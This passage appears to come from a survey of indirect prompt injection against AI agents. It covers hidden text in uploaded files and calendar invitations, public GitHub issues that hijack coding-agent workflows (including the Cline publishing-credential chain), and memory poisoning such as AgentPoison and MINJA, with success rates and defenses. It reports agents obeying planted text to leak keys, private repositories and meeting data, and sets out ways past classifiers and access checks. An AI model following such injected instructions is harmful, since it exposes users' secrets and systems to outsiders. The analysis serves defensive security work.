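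The attack gives the provider added power because, unlike advertising, it lets the provider tailor praise of its product to a stranger's private notes and deliver it through an assistant the stranger trusts. No data leaves the agent, and every statement in the recommendation may be true. The risk to the provider's reputation is therefore a weaker deterrent than in the Alibaba case, because a customer who receives a plausible recommendation has little reason to suspect anything.

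Piet and colleagues distinguish this kind of attack, which they call outcome manipulation, from one that gives the agent a new task. In their proposed design, an agent writes a complete program for the user's task before it reads any outside content. Text like Alibaba Cloud's then couldn't add a step that reads local files. They judged all the tasks in WebArena, a common test of web agents, to be compatible with this design, but they didn't build an agent to test it. Most websites also lack the interface it requires. The design would offer less protection against a seller, because a program that compares three products must still read what each seller has written.

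## Documents and calendar invitations sent to the victim

Anyone who knows a person's email address can send that person a file or a meeting invitation, whereas a website's owner must wait for an agent to visit. How the text in the file or invitation reaches the agent determines what the victim must do for the attack to work.

| Route | What the attacker needs | What the victim must do |
|---|---|---|
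| File that the victim uploads | A way to deliver the file, and a believable reason to use it | Give the file to the agent |
| File shared into a connected drive | The victim's address, and a drive that accepts files from outsiders | Connect the drive, then ask something that makes the agent retrieve the file |
| File attached to a message | The victim's address | Upload the attachment, or use an agent that opens attachments itself |
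| Calendar invitation | The victim's address, and calendar settings that let the invitation in | Ask the agent about upcoming events |

### AgentFlayer and the uploaded file

ChatGPT's Connectors feature lets it search a user's accounts on other services, such as Google Drive, SharePoint and GitHub. In August 2025 the security firm Zenity presented AgentFlayer, a set of attacks on several companies' agents. Zenity Labs' *AgentFlayer* describes the attack on ChatGPT, in which a document led the assistant to steal API keys (secret codes programs use to log in to services) from the victim's Google Drive.

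The document contained instructions in tiny white text. The victim uploaded it and asked for a summary. The hidden text, written as if by the user, said that the summary was a mistake and that they urgently needed keys from their Drive to meet a deadline. ChatGPT searched the Drive, found the keys and put them in the address of an image, so that loading the image sent the keys to the attacker, as in EchoLeak. Imitating the user may have helped, since Ye and colleagues found that models tend to treat text that sounds like a user as the user's own.

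OpenAI had expected attackers to use images this way. ChatGPT checked each image's address before displaying the image, and the check rejected Zenity's first server. But it accepted images stored on Azure, Microsoft's cloud service, where customers can get a log of every request for their files. Zenity put an image there and read the keys in the log. EchoLeak got past Copilot's list of approved sites in much the same way.

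Zenity calls this a "0click" attack because the victim doesn't have to click anything after uploading the file. Press reports described a more dangerous attack, in which the victim never has to choose the file. The Decoder's *An invisible prompt in a Google Doc made ChatGPT access data* reports that sharing the document with the victim was enough, and TechSpot reports that the keys would leak the next time the victim used ChatGPT. A shared file might well turn up when ChatGPT searches a connected drive, but Zenity's written account demonstrates the attack only with an uploaded file.

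Getting someone to upload a file is fairly easy because, as Zenity points out, people give documents to ChatGPT to avoid reading them in full. A malicious employee would be more likely to succeed than an outsider, because they could plant instructions in every document they can edit or send colleagues long files that look trustworthy. The victim must also have connected a drive that holds something worth stealing. An outsider who could previously only send a document can then make ChatGPT search the victim's private files. An employee gains less, since they may already have access to some of those files.

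### Calendar invitations and Gemini

In *Invitation Is All You Need!*, Nassi, Cohen and Yair (2025) attacked Google's Gemini assistant on the web, on phones and in Google Assistant. They put instructions in the titles of calendar invitations and, for a few attacks, in the subject lines of emails. They tested the attacks only on their own accounts and devices.

The attacker needed the victim's email address but no inside knowledge of Gemini. The invitation also had to reach the victim's calendar. Google Calendar can add invitations from everyone, only from known senders, or only after the user responds. Nassi and colleagues expect most people to keep the default setting, though they give no figures. They also note that blocking unknown senders wouldn't stop a spouse, a boss or a former friend, who may have more reason than a stranger to track or film the victim.

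When the victim asked about upcoming events, Gemini's main model, called the orchestrator, passed the request to a calendar agent. That agent returned the list of events, including the title the attacker had written. Google had tried to contain this kind of attack by letting only the orchestrator start other agents and by keeping each agent's working text private. But the orchestrator had to read the calendar agent's answer, which included the attacker's instructions. In one attack, the instructions were to wait until the user wrote something like "thanks" and then open the windows. When the victim thanked Gemini, the orchestrator started the agent that controls the home, which Google's rule allowed it to do.

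On Android phones, the same method could open other apps. Gemini launched Zoom and streamed the victim's video to the attacker's meeting. It also opened the attacker's web page in the browser, which revealed the victim's approximate location. In another test, the page's address contained the titles of six of the victim's meetings, so opening the page sent them to the attacker. Gemini doesn't display images from outside sites, according to Google's *Mitigating prompt injection attacks with a layered defense strategy* (2025), so an attacker can't use them to extract data as in EchoLeak, but opening a web page can also send data to the attacker.

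Nassi and colleagues rated the risk of 14 scenarios, both as they found Gemini and with a set of defenses that they propose:

| Outcome | What Gemini used | Risk as found | Risk with proposed defenses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Streaming the victim's video | Zoom | Critical | Medium |
| Opening the windows | Google Home | Critical | Medium |
| Stealing emails | Browser | Critical | Medium |
| Spreading to the victim's contacts | Browser | Critical | Medium |
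| Stealing details of meetings | Browser | Very high | Medium |
| Phishing | Its own reply | Very high | Medium |
| Abusive messages | Its own reply | High | Low |
| Turning on the boiler | Google Home | High | Low |
| Switching the lights | Google Home | High | Low |
| Locating the victim | Browser | High | Low |
| Spam | Its own reply | Medium | Very low |
| Deleting or adding events | Calendar | Medium | Very low |
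| Downloading a file | Browser | Medium | Very low |
| Disinformation | Long-term memory | Low | Very low |

The paper doesn't demonstrate two of these scenarios. Another researcher had already shown that an injection could alter Gemini's long-term memory, and the paper only argues that the email theft could be extended to spread between contacts. It rates ten of the 14 scenarios, or 71%, high or worse, but gives the figure as 73%, apparently because its table lists the Zoom attack twice, once for invitations and once for email.

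### What the risk ratings measure

Each rating combines the worst harm an attack could do with its likelihood, which is the average of six scores from 0 to 3. A typical attack scored as follows:

- equipment: 3, because a laptop was enough
- expertise: 2, for someone with a computing degree
- window of opportunity: 3, because the attack could happen at any time
- knowledge: 2, because the attacker needed the victim's email address
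- preparation: 3, because it took less than a day
- user interaction: 2, because users often ask about their emails or meetings

The average is 15/6, or 2.5, and an average of 2.4 or more counts as "very likely". An attack that works only when the user asks about recent Google Docs scores 1 for user interaction, because people ask this less often. This lowers the average to 2.33, which counts as "likely", and lowers the risk of an attack with critical harm from critical to very high.

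Averaging the six scores probably understates the importance of the trigger. Five easy conditions can outweigh one that rarely holds, but an injection has no effect if the agent never reads it. The scores also leave out whether the invitation reaches the calendar and whether the victim owns windows that Gemini can open. *The Promptware Kill Chain* (2026) notes that the attack isn't guaranteed to take effect even when the user asks about the calendar. Nassi and colleagues give no success rates, so their ratings are more useful for ranking the possible harms than for estimating how often attacks would work.

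### Google's response and a later attack

Nassi and colleagues reported the attacks to Google on February 22, 2025, and Google asked for 90 days to prepare defenses. It then required users to confirm more of Gemini's sensitive actions, improved its removal of suspicious links, and added classifiers to detect injected instructions. Google says it protected all users before the study came out and reran the original attacks and many variations to check the defenses. It called the scenarios "theoretical" in its statement, although the researchers had filmed the attacks working on Gemini.

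Asking the user to confirm actions should work well against the attacks on the home, because a user who has just asked about meetings would notice a request to open the windows. It does nothing against abusive messages or spam, because Gemini's reply itself causes the harm.

The lower ratings in the table assume the defenses proposed in the paper, not Google's own. One proposed defense compares what Gemini would do with and without the outside text. Nassi and colleagues estimated, without testing it, that an attacker would then need AI expertise, a cluster of graphics processors, detailed knowledge of the defenses and months of preparation. Their scores for these requirements average 1.17, which counts as "unlikely" because it is just below the cutoff of 1.2.

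In January 2026 the security firm Miggo got past the defenses Google had installed. SecurityWeek's *Weaponized Invite Enabled Calendar Data Theft via Google Gemini* reports that Miggo put its instructions in the description of a calendar event. They led Gemini to create a new event containing a summary of the victim's private meetings. Malwarebytes' *Malicious Google Calendar invites could expose private data* (2026) explains that the attacker could read the summary if they could see the new event. At some companies any colleague might be able to see it, while an outsider would need an invitation. The attacker could use the calendar both to deliver the instructions and to receive the data, as with the support ticket in the Supabase attack.

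According to TechBriefly's *Google patches critical Gemini flaw that turned invites into attack vectors* (2026), the instructions escaped detection because they looked harmless. Miggo's attack shows that an attacker can beat a deployed classifier with ordinary language instead of a cluster of processors, though it provides little evidence about the defenses that Nassi and colleagues proposed. Google fixed the flaw behind Miggo's attack as well, and wrote in a later post that indirect injection is not a problem "you 'solve' and move on."

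Criminals already send malicious calendar invitations in large numbers, though the known campaigns target people rather than agents. Zorz (2026), in *Quarantined, but still on your calendar*, reports that the security company Check Point counted a few thousand such emails in April 2026 and more than 740,000 in the first two weeks of October. An invitation may appear on the calendar even when a filter has quarantined the email that carried it. A company that scans only its employees' inboxes could therefore leave injected text on their calendars, where an agent will read it.

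### Choosing a file or coming across it

A user who uploads a file has decided to trust it and may have looked at it first. A careful user can refuse a file from a stranger. Once the user uploads a file, however, the agent will almost certainly read it, because the user is asking about it.

When an agent searches a connected drive or mailbox, the user doesn't have to select the attacker's file or email, but it has to rank above others in the search. The EchoLeak attack therefore used a long email covering many subjects. BeyondMachines' *ZombieAgent attack techniques exploit ChatGPT connectors to steal data* also separates a later set of attacks on ChatGPT by whether the user selects the malicious content. It describes a malicious email that ChatGPT finds in the inbox as zero-click, and a shared document that the victim asks ChatGPT to summarize as one-click.

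A calendar invitation avoids most of this competition because a week contains a limited number of events, an assistant that lists them has to read every title, and the attacker sets the date. Nassi and colleagues call their attack "1/2-click" because the victim only has to ask a question that many people ask every day. They also note that an attacker can target more people just by sending more invitations. To get a file uploaded, the attacker needs a plausible pretext for each victim or group of victims, so this method suits an attacker who has a particular target and knows something about their work.

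### Hidden text

AgentFlayer hides its instructions in white text on a white page. The color hides them only from a person who opens the file, because software that extracts a document's text gets the same characters whatever their color. Black text would probably have worked just as well on ChatGPT, provided that the victim didn't notice it before uploading the file.

A victim can also miss text in ordinary lettering, which Nassi and colleagues used for their titles. Daily Security Review's *Google Calendar Invites Let Researchers Hijack Gemini in Stealthy Prompt-Injection Attack* explains that the calendar list showed only five events, so an attacker could send six invitations and leave the malicious one behind a "Show more" button. Gemini still read the hidden invitation. A victim who uses a voice assistant may not look at a screen.

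Attackers hide text in practice. *Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the security company Barracuda found phishing emails designed to manipulate both the recipient and their AI assistant. *Prompt Injections Just Proved Something SEO Has Known For 25 Years* (Walsh, 2026) reports white-on-white text in a US court filing. A scanner that looks for invisible text could catch such cases, and this may be easier than catching well-disguised visible instructions because honest documents seldom need white text on a white page, but a file that passes the scan may still be unsafe.

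Hiding text can also make the attack fail. Many web agents work from screenshots, and they may be no better than a person at reading white text on a white background.

### Tests of hostile documents in 2026

*When the Spec Sheet Lies* (November 2026) tested five models that wrote compliance documents from specifications containing injections. The attacks succeeded 84 to 90% of the time against three small open models and 56% of the time against GPT-4o. Those four models date from 2024 or earlier. The attacks succeeded 10.7% of the time against Claude Sonnet 5, a 2026 model.

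Success rates varied widely by type of attack. Attempts to override Claude's instructions never worked, attempts to leak information worked 2% of the time, and attempts to suppress content worked 5% of the time. Since these rates are all well below Claude's average, attempts to falsify the document must have worked considerably more often. Against GPT-4o, falsification attempts succeeded every time. Falsification is also harder for a user to notice than theft, because the agent produces the requested document and it looks normal. However, the specifications were synthetic and the models only had to write, so the results don't show how often a hostile file would make an agent misuse its tools.

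Broader tests of agents measure how often attacks succeed, though not for documents alone. *INFUSE* (2026) tested 19 models and found that 19.6% of attacks succeeded when a language model judged the results, and 15.4% when automatic checks did. No model explicitly refused more than 1% of the time, so users would rarely have received a warning. *LivePI* (2026) tried 50 email attacks on each model and found success rates between 2% and 20%. All these rates assume that the agent reads the hostile text, so the risk to a particular user is lower, by an amount that depends on how the text is delivered.

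Neelou, Malenkovich and Polyakov rated 100 agents in *AI Risk Quadrant for Agent Security* (2026) and found that 11% were both highly capable and well defended. Another 33% were well defended but had narrower abilities, so 44% met the rating's standard for defenses. The headline of Tech Times' *AI Agents Fail Security Test* (2026) misreports this result as only 11% of agents "surviving" a single hostile document, though no such test took place.

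The same report does claim that one hostile document can compromise almost any agent in production, based on the finding that nearly all of them have the three parts of Willison's lethal trifecta. Having all three makes an attack possible, but the finding doesn't show how often one would succeed. The project's leader, Adversa AI, sells security for AI agents, so it benefits if customers think agents are unsafe. Adversa scores each agent's default settings using vendors' documents, known flaws and outside research, and its published method doesn't include attacking the agents. It also gives little or no credit for defenses the vendor hasn't documented, so some agents may have scored badly because their vendors disclose little.

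## Public GitHub issues read by coding agents

GitHub is a site where programmers store and discuss code. Each project has a repository, which holds its files and their history. On a public project, anyone with a free account can normally open an issue, such as a bug report, and comment on other people's issues. To propose a change to the code, an outsider edits a copy of the repository, called a fork, and opens a pull request, which asks the maintainers to accept the edits. Only people with write access can accept them, but an outsider can still write text that a maintainer's agent will read.

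### A public issue and private repositories

Invariant Labs' *GitHub MCP Exploited* (2025) describes how a public issue led a developer's agent to reveal private repositories. WASP had tested hostile issues on a copy of GitLab, but this agent worked on GitHub itself. The agent was Anthropic's Claude Desktop, running Claude 4 Opus and connected to a GitHub account through GitHub's official MCP server. Invariant set up the account for the demonstration, with a public repository for a Pac-Man game and several private ones.

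Invariant put its instructions in an issue on the public repository. When the user asked Claude to look at the open issues there, Claude read the instructions, fetched information from the private repositories, and copied it into a new pull request on the public repository. The information included the names of private projects, the user's salary, and their plan to move to South America.

The attacker needed only a GitHub account. The victim had to connect the agent to both public and private repositories and then ask about issues, a routine request. By default, users of Claude Desktop must confirm each tool call, so an attentive user could have stopped the attack. Invariant says many users choose to allow every call, but it gives no figures.

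The MCP server had no bug to fix, because it did only what the user's account allowed. Invariant recommended limiting an agent to one repository per session, and it sells software that enforces that limit. GitHub (2025) announced in August that its server would scan tool calls involving public repositories for passwords, keys and other credentials, but that scan would probably have missed a salary or a plan to move abroad.

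A later attack worked on GitHub's own product for running agents automatically. Levi reports in *GitLost* that an issue on an organization's public repository could make the agent reveal data from the organization's private repositories. Levi works for Noma, which also found ForcedLeak.

### Workflows and their secrets

Invariant's attacker had to wait for the developer to ask about issues, but an automated workflow can remove that wait. A workflow is a file in the repository that lists jobs for GitHub to run at a set time or when something happens, such as someone opening an issue. Outsiders can often start a workflow, though they can't add or change one.

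GitHub runs each job on a runner, usually a temporary virtual machine. Microsoft (2026) explains that a runner may receive the project's files, a token for acting on the repository, credentials for cloud services, keys for other companies' services, and tokens for publishing software. OWASP's *GitHub Actions Security Cheat Sheet* notes that many of these credentials are long-lived, so an attacker who steals them could keep using them after the job ends.

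Many maintainers now use GitHub workflows to run agents that label issues, look for duplicates or review pull requests. If such an agent runs on every new issue, an attacker can trigger the attack by opening one, and no maintainer has to do anything. This attack fits the term "zero-click" better than EchoLeak does, because EchoLeak's attacker had to wait for an employee to ask a question. The attacker also needs little inside knowledge, because anyone can read a public repository's workflow files, which show what starts the agent and which tools it has.

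### From an issue to Cline's publishing credentials

Cline is an open-source AI coding assistant that programmers run as a code editor extension or from the command line. Its makers have announced five million installs. On December 21, 2025, they added a workflow in which Claude investigated and replied to each new GitHub issue. In *Clinejection*, Khan explains how a stranger could have used this workflow to publish software under Cline's name. Cline's *Post-mortem* confirms the settings involved and how they made this possible.

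Anyone with a GitHub account could start the workflow, and Claude could run shell commands, which means it could run almost any program on the runner. Cline now describes this combination as "functionally equivalent to giving every GitHub user shell access." The attack had four stages:

1. The attacker opens an issue with instructions in its title. Claude follows them and installs a software package that the attacker has prepared, which runs the attacker's code on the runner.
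2. That code replaces files in the repository's cache, where jobs store material that they expect to need again. The triage job shared this cache with other jobs.
3. A separate job, which publishes a test version of Cline every night, loads the altered files and runs the attacker's code. This job holds credentials for npm, a public registry of software packages, and for two stores that distribute editor extensions.
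4. The attacker uses the stolen credentials to publish an altered version of Cline.

The attacker had to fool a model only at the first stage. The later stages used techniques that had already worked against automated builds before anyone added agents to them.

Khan reported the flaw to Cline on January 1, 2026, wrote several more times without getting a substantive answer, and published the findings on February 9. Cline removed the workflow within 30 minutes and began replacing its credentials, but it deleted the wrong npm token and left the exposed one active. The next day, an anonymous person emailed Khan to say they had working credentials. Khan passed this on, and Cline replied that it had replaced all of its credentials.

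On February 17, someone used the remaining token to publish version 2.3.0 of Cline's command-line tool. The only addition was a script that also installed OpenClaw, a legitimate open-source AI agent. The release stayed up for about eight hours. Cline found no unauthorized versions of its editor extensions.

Khan demonstrated only the start of the chain, while the evidence for what the attacker did is strongest at the end:

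| Stage | Khan's demonstration | What happened to Cline |
|---|---|---|
| An issue makes Claude run outside code | Worked in every attempt on a copy of the repository | Likely, but not publicly confirmed |
| Altered files enter the cache | None on Cline, though Khan had used the technique in other research | Unusual failures in nightly jobs from January 31 to February 3 suggest it |
| The nightly job gives up its credentials | None | Someone obtained the npm token |
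| An unauthorized version goes out | None | Version 2.3.0 of the command-line tool |

The failures in the nightly jobs resemble the traces of a cache-tampering tool that Khan had published earlier. *Agent Compromised by Agent To Deploy an Agent*, an outside investigation, concludes that the attacker found Khan's test material on GitHub before Khan announced the flaw, and then stole the secrets through the triage workflow. SafeDep's *AI Agent Cline v2.3.0 Compromised*, however, notes that nobody has publicly confirmed how the theft took place. The attacker would not have needed to invent much, because the security company Aikido had publicly described the same kind of misconfiguration in December 2025, after reproducing an attack in a private test.

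Cline rates the actual harm as low because the added software was benign, the release was available only briefly, and it affected only the command-line tool. But the attacker chose what to add, so the harmless result is little evidence of how good Cline's defenses were. The attacker could have used the same token to deliver malware to everyone who installed that version.

### Why the triage job looked safer than it was

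Someone assessing the triage job alone could reasonably have rated the risk as modest. The job could read the code, which was public anyway, and write to issues, but it couldn't change the code. According to Khan, the only secret directly at risk was Cline's key for Anthropic's models. The worst outcomes would then have been vandalized issues and someone else using Anthropic's models at Cline's expense.

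The greater danger came from other parts of the repository. The nightly job relied on a cache that the triage job could alter. The nightly job's credentials could also be used to publish the regular version of Cline, because the two extension stores tie credentials to a publisher rather than a product, and Cline used one npm package for both versions. An attacker who started as a registered GitHub user could therefore publish code that would run on the computers of Cline's users.

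Estimating the risk requires tracing what a job can change and what else relies on it, which can lower the estimate as well as raise it. If the nightly job had not used the cache, the same injection would have exposed the Anthropic key but not the publishing credentials by this route. If the nightly credentials had worked only for test versions, the attacker could have reached only people who installed test versions.

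Cline has since removed the cache from every workflow that handles publishing credentials, and it no longer uses long-lived npm tokens. Both changes would help even if a model followed every injected instruction. Cline also says that any future AI triage will be read-only and have no shell access.

### Who can start the agent, what it can run and which secrets it sees

Cline built its workflow with Claude Code GitHub Actions, a ready-made component from Anthropic. The component's default settings would have kept a stranger from starting the agent, but Cline had changed them to let anyone start it. According to Anthropic's current documentation, *Claude Code GitHub Actions*, a user needs write access to trigger a run through an issue or pull request, and automated accounts can't trigger one unless the project lists them.

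Anthropic's security documentation warned that this exception was risky. But in *Poisoning Claude Code*, RyotaK (2026) found it in Anthropic's own example issue-triage workflow, and says many projects inherited the problem from there. The default does not suit triage, because a project that wants an agent to answer strangers as soon as they write has to let strangers start the agent.

The write-access check applies only to the person who starts the agent. If a maintainer asks Claude to fix a bug that a stranger reported, the run passes the check and Claude reads the stranger's text. An attacker must therefore wait for a maintainer to start a run, but the injection can still work. Scheduled runs skip the check. Anthropic's documentation gives the example of a daily summary of open issues, which would include strangers' text. The agent in that example has only two tools, both read-only, so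 an injection could do little beyond distorting the summary.

The project separately chooses which tools the agent may use. Under Anthropic's current defaults, an agent given plain-text instructions cannot use a shell or GitHub's functions until the project grants access. Cline had given its agent a shell, file editing and web access.

Removing an agent's tools doesn't help if another program acts on the agent's answer. *Demystifying and Detecting Agentic Workflow Injection Vulnerabilities in GitHub Actions* (Wang, Hou and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from the repository of OpenAI's coding agent, Codex. Anyone could start an agent that read each new issue and chose labels for it. A later step in the workflow then applied those labels. A wrong label does little harm, but a project could use the same arrangement to decide whether to merge code or publish a release.

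Access to secrets depends partly on the event that starts the workflow. Apache's *Important Security Information for GitHub Actions*, written for its open-source projects, explains that a workflow started by an ordinary pull request from a fork gets no secrets and can only read the repository. Another trigger runs on the same pull requests but provides secrets and usually write access, and Apache rates misconfiguring it as critical. Projects that accept pull requests from strangers can therefore face very different risks depending on the trigger they use.

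A pull request can also give an outsider more influence over an agent than an issue does. Many coding agents look for project instruction files in the repository, and a pull request can add or change them. *GitInject (2026)* ran 11 kinds of attack on live workflows with agents from four providers. Its main finding was that content from an unmerged pull request could reach the agent as guidance from the project itself. The outsider thus gains some of the influence that normally requires permission to commit code.

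Microsoft advises applying Meta's two-of-three rule to workflows. Under this rule, an agent should have at most two of the following: exposure to untrusted input, access to secrets, and the ability to change things or communicate externally. A triage agent for public issues has to accept untrusted input, so it should lack one of the other two, but Cline's agent had all three.

### Ways around the checks in 2026

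In January 2026, RyotaK reported a way to bypass the write-access check in Anthropic's component. The check let through any GitHub App, a type of automated account, on the assumption that a repository's administrators had approved it. But anyone can create one and use it to open an issue on a public repository they don't control. Some workflows also checked that the account belonged to a person, but those with preset instructions did not.

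Anthropic used the component in the same repository that holds the component's source code. An attacker who took over that repository could have added malicious code to a tool that many other projects run. Anthropic fixed the bypass within four days and rated RyotaK's findings 7.8 out of 10 under CVSS version 4.

RyotaK also described an attack through two workflows with different rules. An outsider could use an open triage agent to obtain a token for editing issues, wait for a trusted user to ask Claude for help in an issue, and alter that issue before Claude read it. The second workflow would accept the altered text because a trusted user had started the run, and the attacker could then use that workflow's permissions to take over the repository. As in the Cline case, the first workflow's permissions seemed minor, because they only allowed editing issues. Anthropic now has the component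 ignore text edited after the trigger.

Microsoft found a gap in how the component protected secrets. Anthropic had removed secrets from the environment where Claude ran shell commands, but Claude's file-reading tool ran outside that protection and could still reach them. In Microsoft's laboratory test, an injection led Claude to read an API key and disguise it so that GitHub's scanner didn't recognize it. Anthropic fixed the flaw on May 5, six days after Microsoft reported it.

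Exploiting a flaw reported in August required more access. Jha's *How a Triage User Injects Into a Claude Code Action Write Run* describes an attacker with GitHub's triage role, which lets someone manage labels and issues but not change code. A maintainer could start Claude by adding a label to an issue, and Claude was supposed to ignore anything posted afterward. But the attacker could make later comments count as part of what the maintainer had approved. In the test on a local repository with made-up credentials, Claude wrote the attacker's value to a file and committed it.

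Here the attacker needed a role granted by the project, a suitable task from a maintainer, and a short interval before Claude collected the comments. Far fewer people could therefore carry out this attack than the one on Cline. Anthropic rated it 7.5, slightly below RyotaK's findings. As of August 24, Jha had no confirmation of a fixed version.

RyotaK has reported about 50 flaws that let attackers bypass Claude Code's permission system and run commands, and advises projects not to let outsiders start the agent. This advice is hard to follow for projects that rely on the public for bug reports, but a default setting protects less than it appears to in the documentation.

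### How many projects are exposed, and how many attacks occur

To find exposed projects, Wang and colleagues traced how outsiders' text moved through 13,392 workflows that used AI components. They confirmed 496 exploitable flaws under their assumptions. They prioritized reporting 187 previously unknown flaws and received 26 replies from maintainers, who accepted or fixed 24 of the flaws. The flaws vary in seriousness because some agents can do little more than comment or apply labels.

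They also found that only 21 of 1,033 components offered an explicit way to control who could start them. This figure overstates the gap, because 301 of the components didn't use a language model and only 160 were agents that could act. But even if all 21 were among those agents, only 13% of the agents would have had such a control.

Actual attacks seem to be rare. *Who Is Prompt-Injecting Coding Agents?* (Nakibly and Babo, 2026) searched 142.7 million issues, pull requests and comments for text that GitHub hides from human readers but that agents receive. It found 43 attacks, about one per 3.3 million items. More than half targeted the maintainers' own agents for triage, review or automated jobs. One in five named the target agent's real tools or output fields, so those attackers had evidently read the project's workflow file. In one case from July 2026, an ordinary-looking bug report for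 Google's Gemini command-line tool contained hidden instructions to expose the workflow's GitHub token.

This rate doesn't measure the risk to a project that runs an open agent, because attackers ignore most repositories, while a popular tool with publishing credentials is an obvious target. The search also covered only hidden text, so it would have missed an injection in an issue's visible title, like the one Khan tested.

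Nakibly and Babo replayed the 43 attacks on five models. One small, fast model carried out 19% of them. None succeeded once they removed HTML comments, where attackers usually hide instructions, from the text before the model read it. Any project can easily take this precaution, but it would not have protected Cline from instructions in an issue title.

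## Agent memory, from direct database access to ordinary queries

Most of the attacks described so far take effect in the session in which the agent reads the attacker's text. An attack on an agent's long-term memory, the records it keeps between sessions, can take effect weeks later.

In one common design, each record contains a past request and the steps the agent took to answer it. When a new request arrives, the software retrieves the few records with the most similar requests and gives them to the model as worked examples. An agent asked about a prescription in hospital records might also receive three of its earlier answers about prescriptions. Models tend to imitate such examples, so good records improve the agent's work and a bad one can mislead it.

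An attack on memory therefore has three stages. The attacker's record must get into the store, the software must retrieve it for a later request, and the model must follow it. Success at one stage doesn't guarantee success at the next.

### Writing records directly

*AgentPoison* (Chen, Xiang and colleagues, 2024) assumes an attacker who can write a few records into the agent's database. Each planted record contained an ordinary request with a secret phrase added, followed by a harmful response, such as an order for a self-driving car to stop suddenly. If a later request contained the phrase, the software retrieved the planted records and the model copied the harmful response. Requests without the phrase retrieved normal records, so the agent seemed to work as usual.

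As in Copilot's search, a program called an embedding model represents each text as a point, and the software retrieves the texts nearest the request. The attacker uses the model's internal parameters to find a phrase that moves any request containing it into a region where the only nearby records are the planted ones. Phrases found this way also worked with other embedding models, including one from OpenAI whose parameters outsiders can't obtain.

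The team tested agents for driving, answering questions and handling hospital records. With fewer than 0.1% of the records poisoned, requests containing the phrase retrieved planted records 82% of the time, and the whole attack succeeded 63% of the time. The abstract reports an average attack success rate above 80%, which fits the retrieval rate but not the success rate of the whole attack.

Write access to an agent's own memory is privileged. Chen and colleagues argue that an attacker might get it if another company hosts the memory, or if the agent relies on a source anyone can edit, such as Wikipedia. A Wikipedia editor is an outsider who would gain a great deal from the attack, but Wikipedia is not a record of the agent's past tasks. An administrator who can write to a hospital agent's memory can probably change its instructions too, so the attack would mainly help them hide the tampering.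 Either attacker must also get the secret phrase into a later request.

### Getting the agent to write the record

*Memory Injection Attacks on LLM Agents via Query-Only Interaction* (Dong, Xu and colleagues, 2025) presents MINJA, an attack that needs neither write access nor a secret phrase. The attacker is an ordinary user who asks the agent questions, and the agent saves each question with its own reasoning. In the hospital example, the attacker wants anyone who later asks about one patient to get another patient's data. As in direct injection, the attacker types to the agent, but the victim is a different user.

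The attacker can choose the question in each record but can't write the agent's answer. A model also might not copy an unexplained switch from a question about one patient to an answer about another. MINJA therefore uses "bridging steps", short reasoning steps that give a false but plausible explanation for the switch. To make the agent produce these steps itself, the attacker adds an "indication prompt" to an otherwise normal question.

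A victim's question won't contain the added text, so the software may not treat it as similar to the attacker's question. The attacker therefore repeats the question several times and removes a little more of the added text each time, which Dong and colleagues call progressive shortening. The agent retrieves its earlier faulty answers as examples and continues to reason the same way. The last record combines a normal question with faulty reasoning, so the agent is likely to retrieve it for a victim's question.

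The team tested MINJA on a hospital-records agent, a shopping agent and a question-answering agent, using GPT-4 and GPT-4o. On average, 98.2% of injections produced the faulty reasoning and entered memory, and the agents then responded with that reasoning to 76.8% of the victims' later questions. The second figure was 57% for swapping patients, 90% for swapping medications, and 99% for redirecting purchases by the GPT-4o shopping agent.

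These agents had few other records in memory. The hospital agent started with four legitimate records and the other two with none, and the team mixed in only 30 to 50 ordinary questions during each attack. When the team varied this number, the success rate of the patient swaps fell from 68.9% with 25 ordinary questions to 31.1% with 100, while the medication and shopping attacks hardly weakened.

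### A memory shared between users

Dong and colleagues state one remaining assumption about the agent, which is that all its users share one memory. If each user has a separate memory, a MINJA attacker can mislead only themselves. Dong and colleagues reply that an attacker could still hijack the victim's account. That is much harder to do, and MINJA would then add less, because the hijacker can already see and do whatever the account's owner can.

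Shared memory is useful when people ask similar questions. In a hospital, for example, an answer that worked for one doctor can help the next. *MemPoison* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of Claude Tag, Anthropic's assistant for the workplace chat program Slack. One agent serves everyone in a channel and builds a lasting memory of the channel's conversations.

Who can carry out the attack depends on who shares the memory. On a public service, it could be anyone who registers. In a hospital or a Slack channel, it is a colleague or someone who has taken over a colleague's account. A hospital employee may already be able to look up both patients, so MINJA gives them little new data, but it lets them influence the answers that other staff receive. The victim only has to ask a normal question about the patient.

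### Retests with legitimate records in place

An agent in regular use would have many legitimate records in memory before an attack began. In *Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents*, Sunil, Sinha and colleagues (2026) repeated the MINJA attack on a hospital-records agent. They tested it first with an empty memory and then with six legitimate records, two of them about the victim patient.

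| Model | Memory at the start | Injections that worked | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | Empty | 100% | 62% |
| GPT-4o-mini | Six legitimate records | 26.67% | 6.67% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Empty | 100% | 52.94% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Six legitimate records | 99.95% | 0% |

The attack failed at different stages on the two models. With GPT-4o-mini, most injections no longer produced the faulty reasoning. Nearly all injections still succeeded with Llama, but the model followed the legitimate examples when answering the victim's question.

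The experiment was small, with one pair of patients, one question and 50 versions of the indication prompt. The agent retrieved at most three records at a time. In a variant with four attack queries instead of two, retrieving ten records raised the success rate to 38% on GPT-4o-mini and 27% on Llama, because more of the attacker's records reached the model along with the good ones.

Sunil and colleagues conclude that the much larger memory of a real hospital system would make the attack very difficult. A larger test in *MAFIA* (Chen, Gao and colleagues, August 2026) suggests that size alone isn't enough to stop it. Against hospital agents with 5,842 legitimate records, MINJA succeeded 60% of the time for patients and 66% for medications. Against a shopping agent with 2,000 records, it succeeded only 9% of the time.

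Two differences help explain why the hospital results disagree. Chen, Gao and colleagues had removed every record about the patients under attack, so there were no directly competing records to retrieve instead of the attacker's. In the smaller test, two relevant records had made a large difference. The teams also retrieved records differently. Sunil and colleagues used edit distance, which counts the single-character changes needed to turn one text into another, so any text the attacker adds makes a record look less similar. When Chen, Gao and colleagues tried edit distance, MINJA's records reached the top four results for only 4% of victims' questions, down from 75% with their usual method, which compares meaning.

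Even among methods that compare meaning, the choice of embedding model mattered. On three pairs of patients, MINJA succeeded 60 to 66% of the time with the model from the main test, but only 7 to 18% with the one Dong and colleagues had used for their hospital agent. An attacker who types questions can't choose the embedding model and may not know which one the agent uses. The agent is probably most vulnerable on subjects nobody has asked about before, but the attacker can't easily check which subjects those are either.

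### Screening what goes into memory

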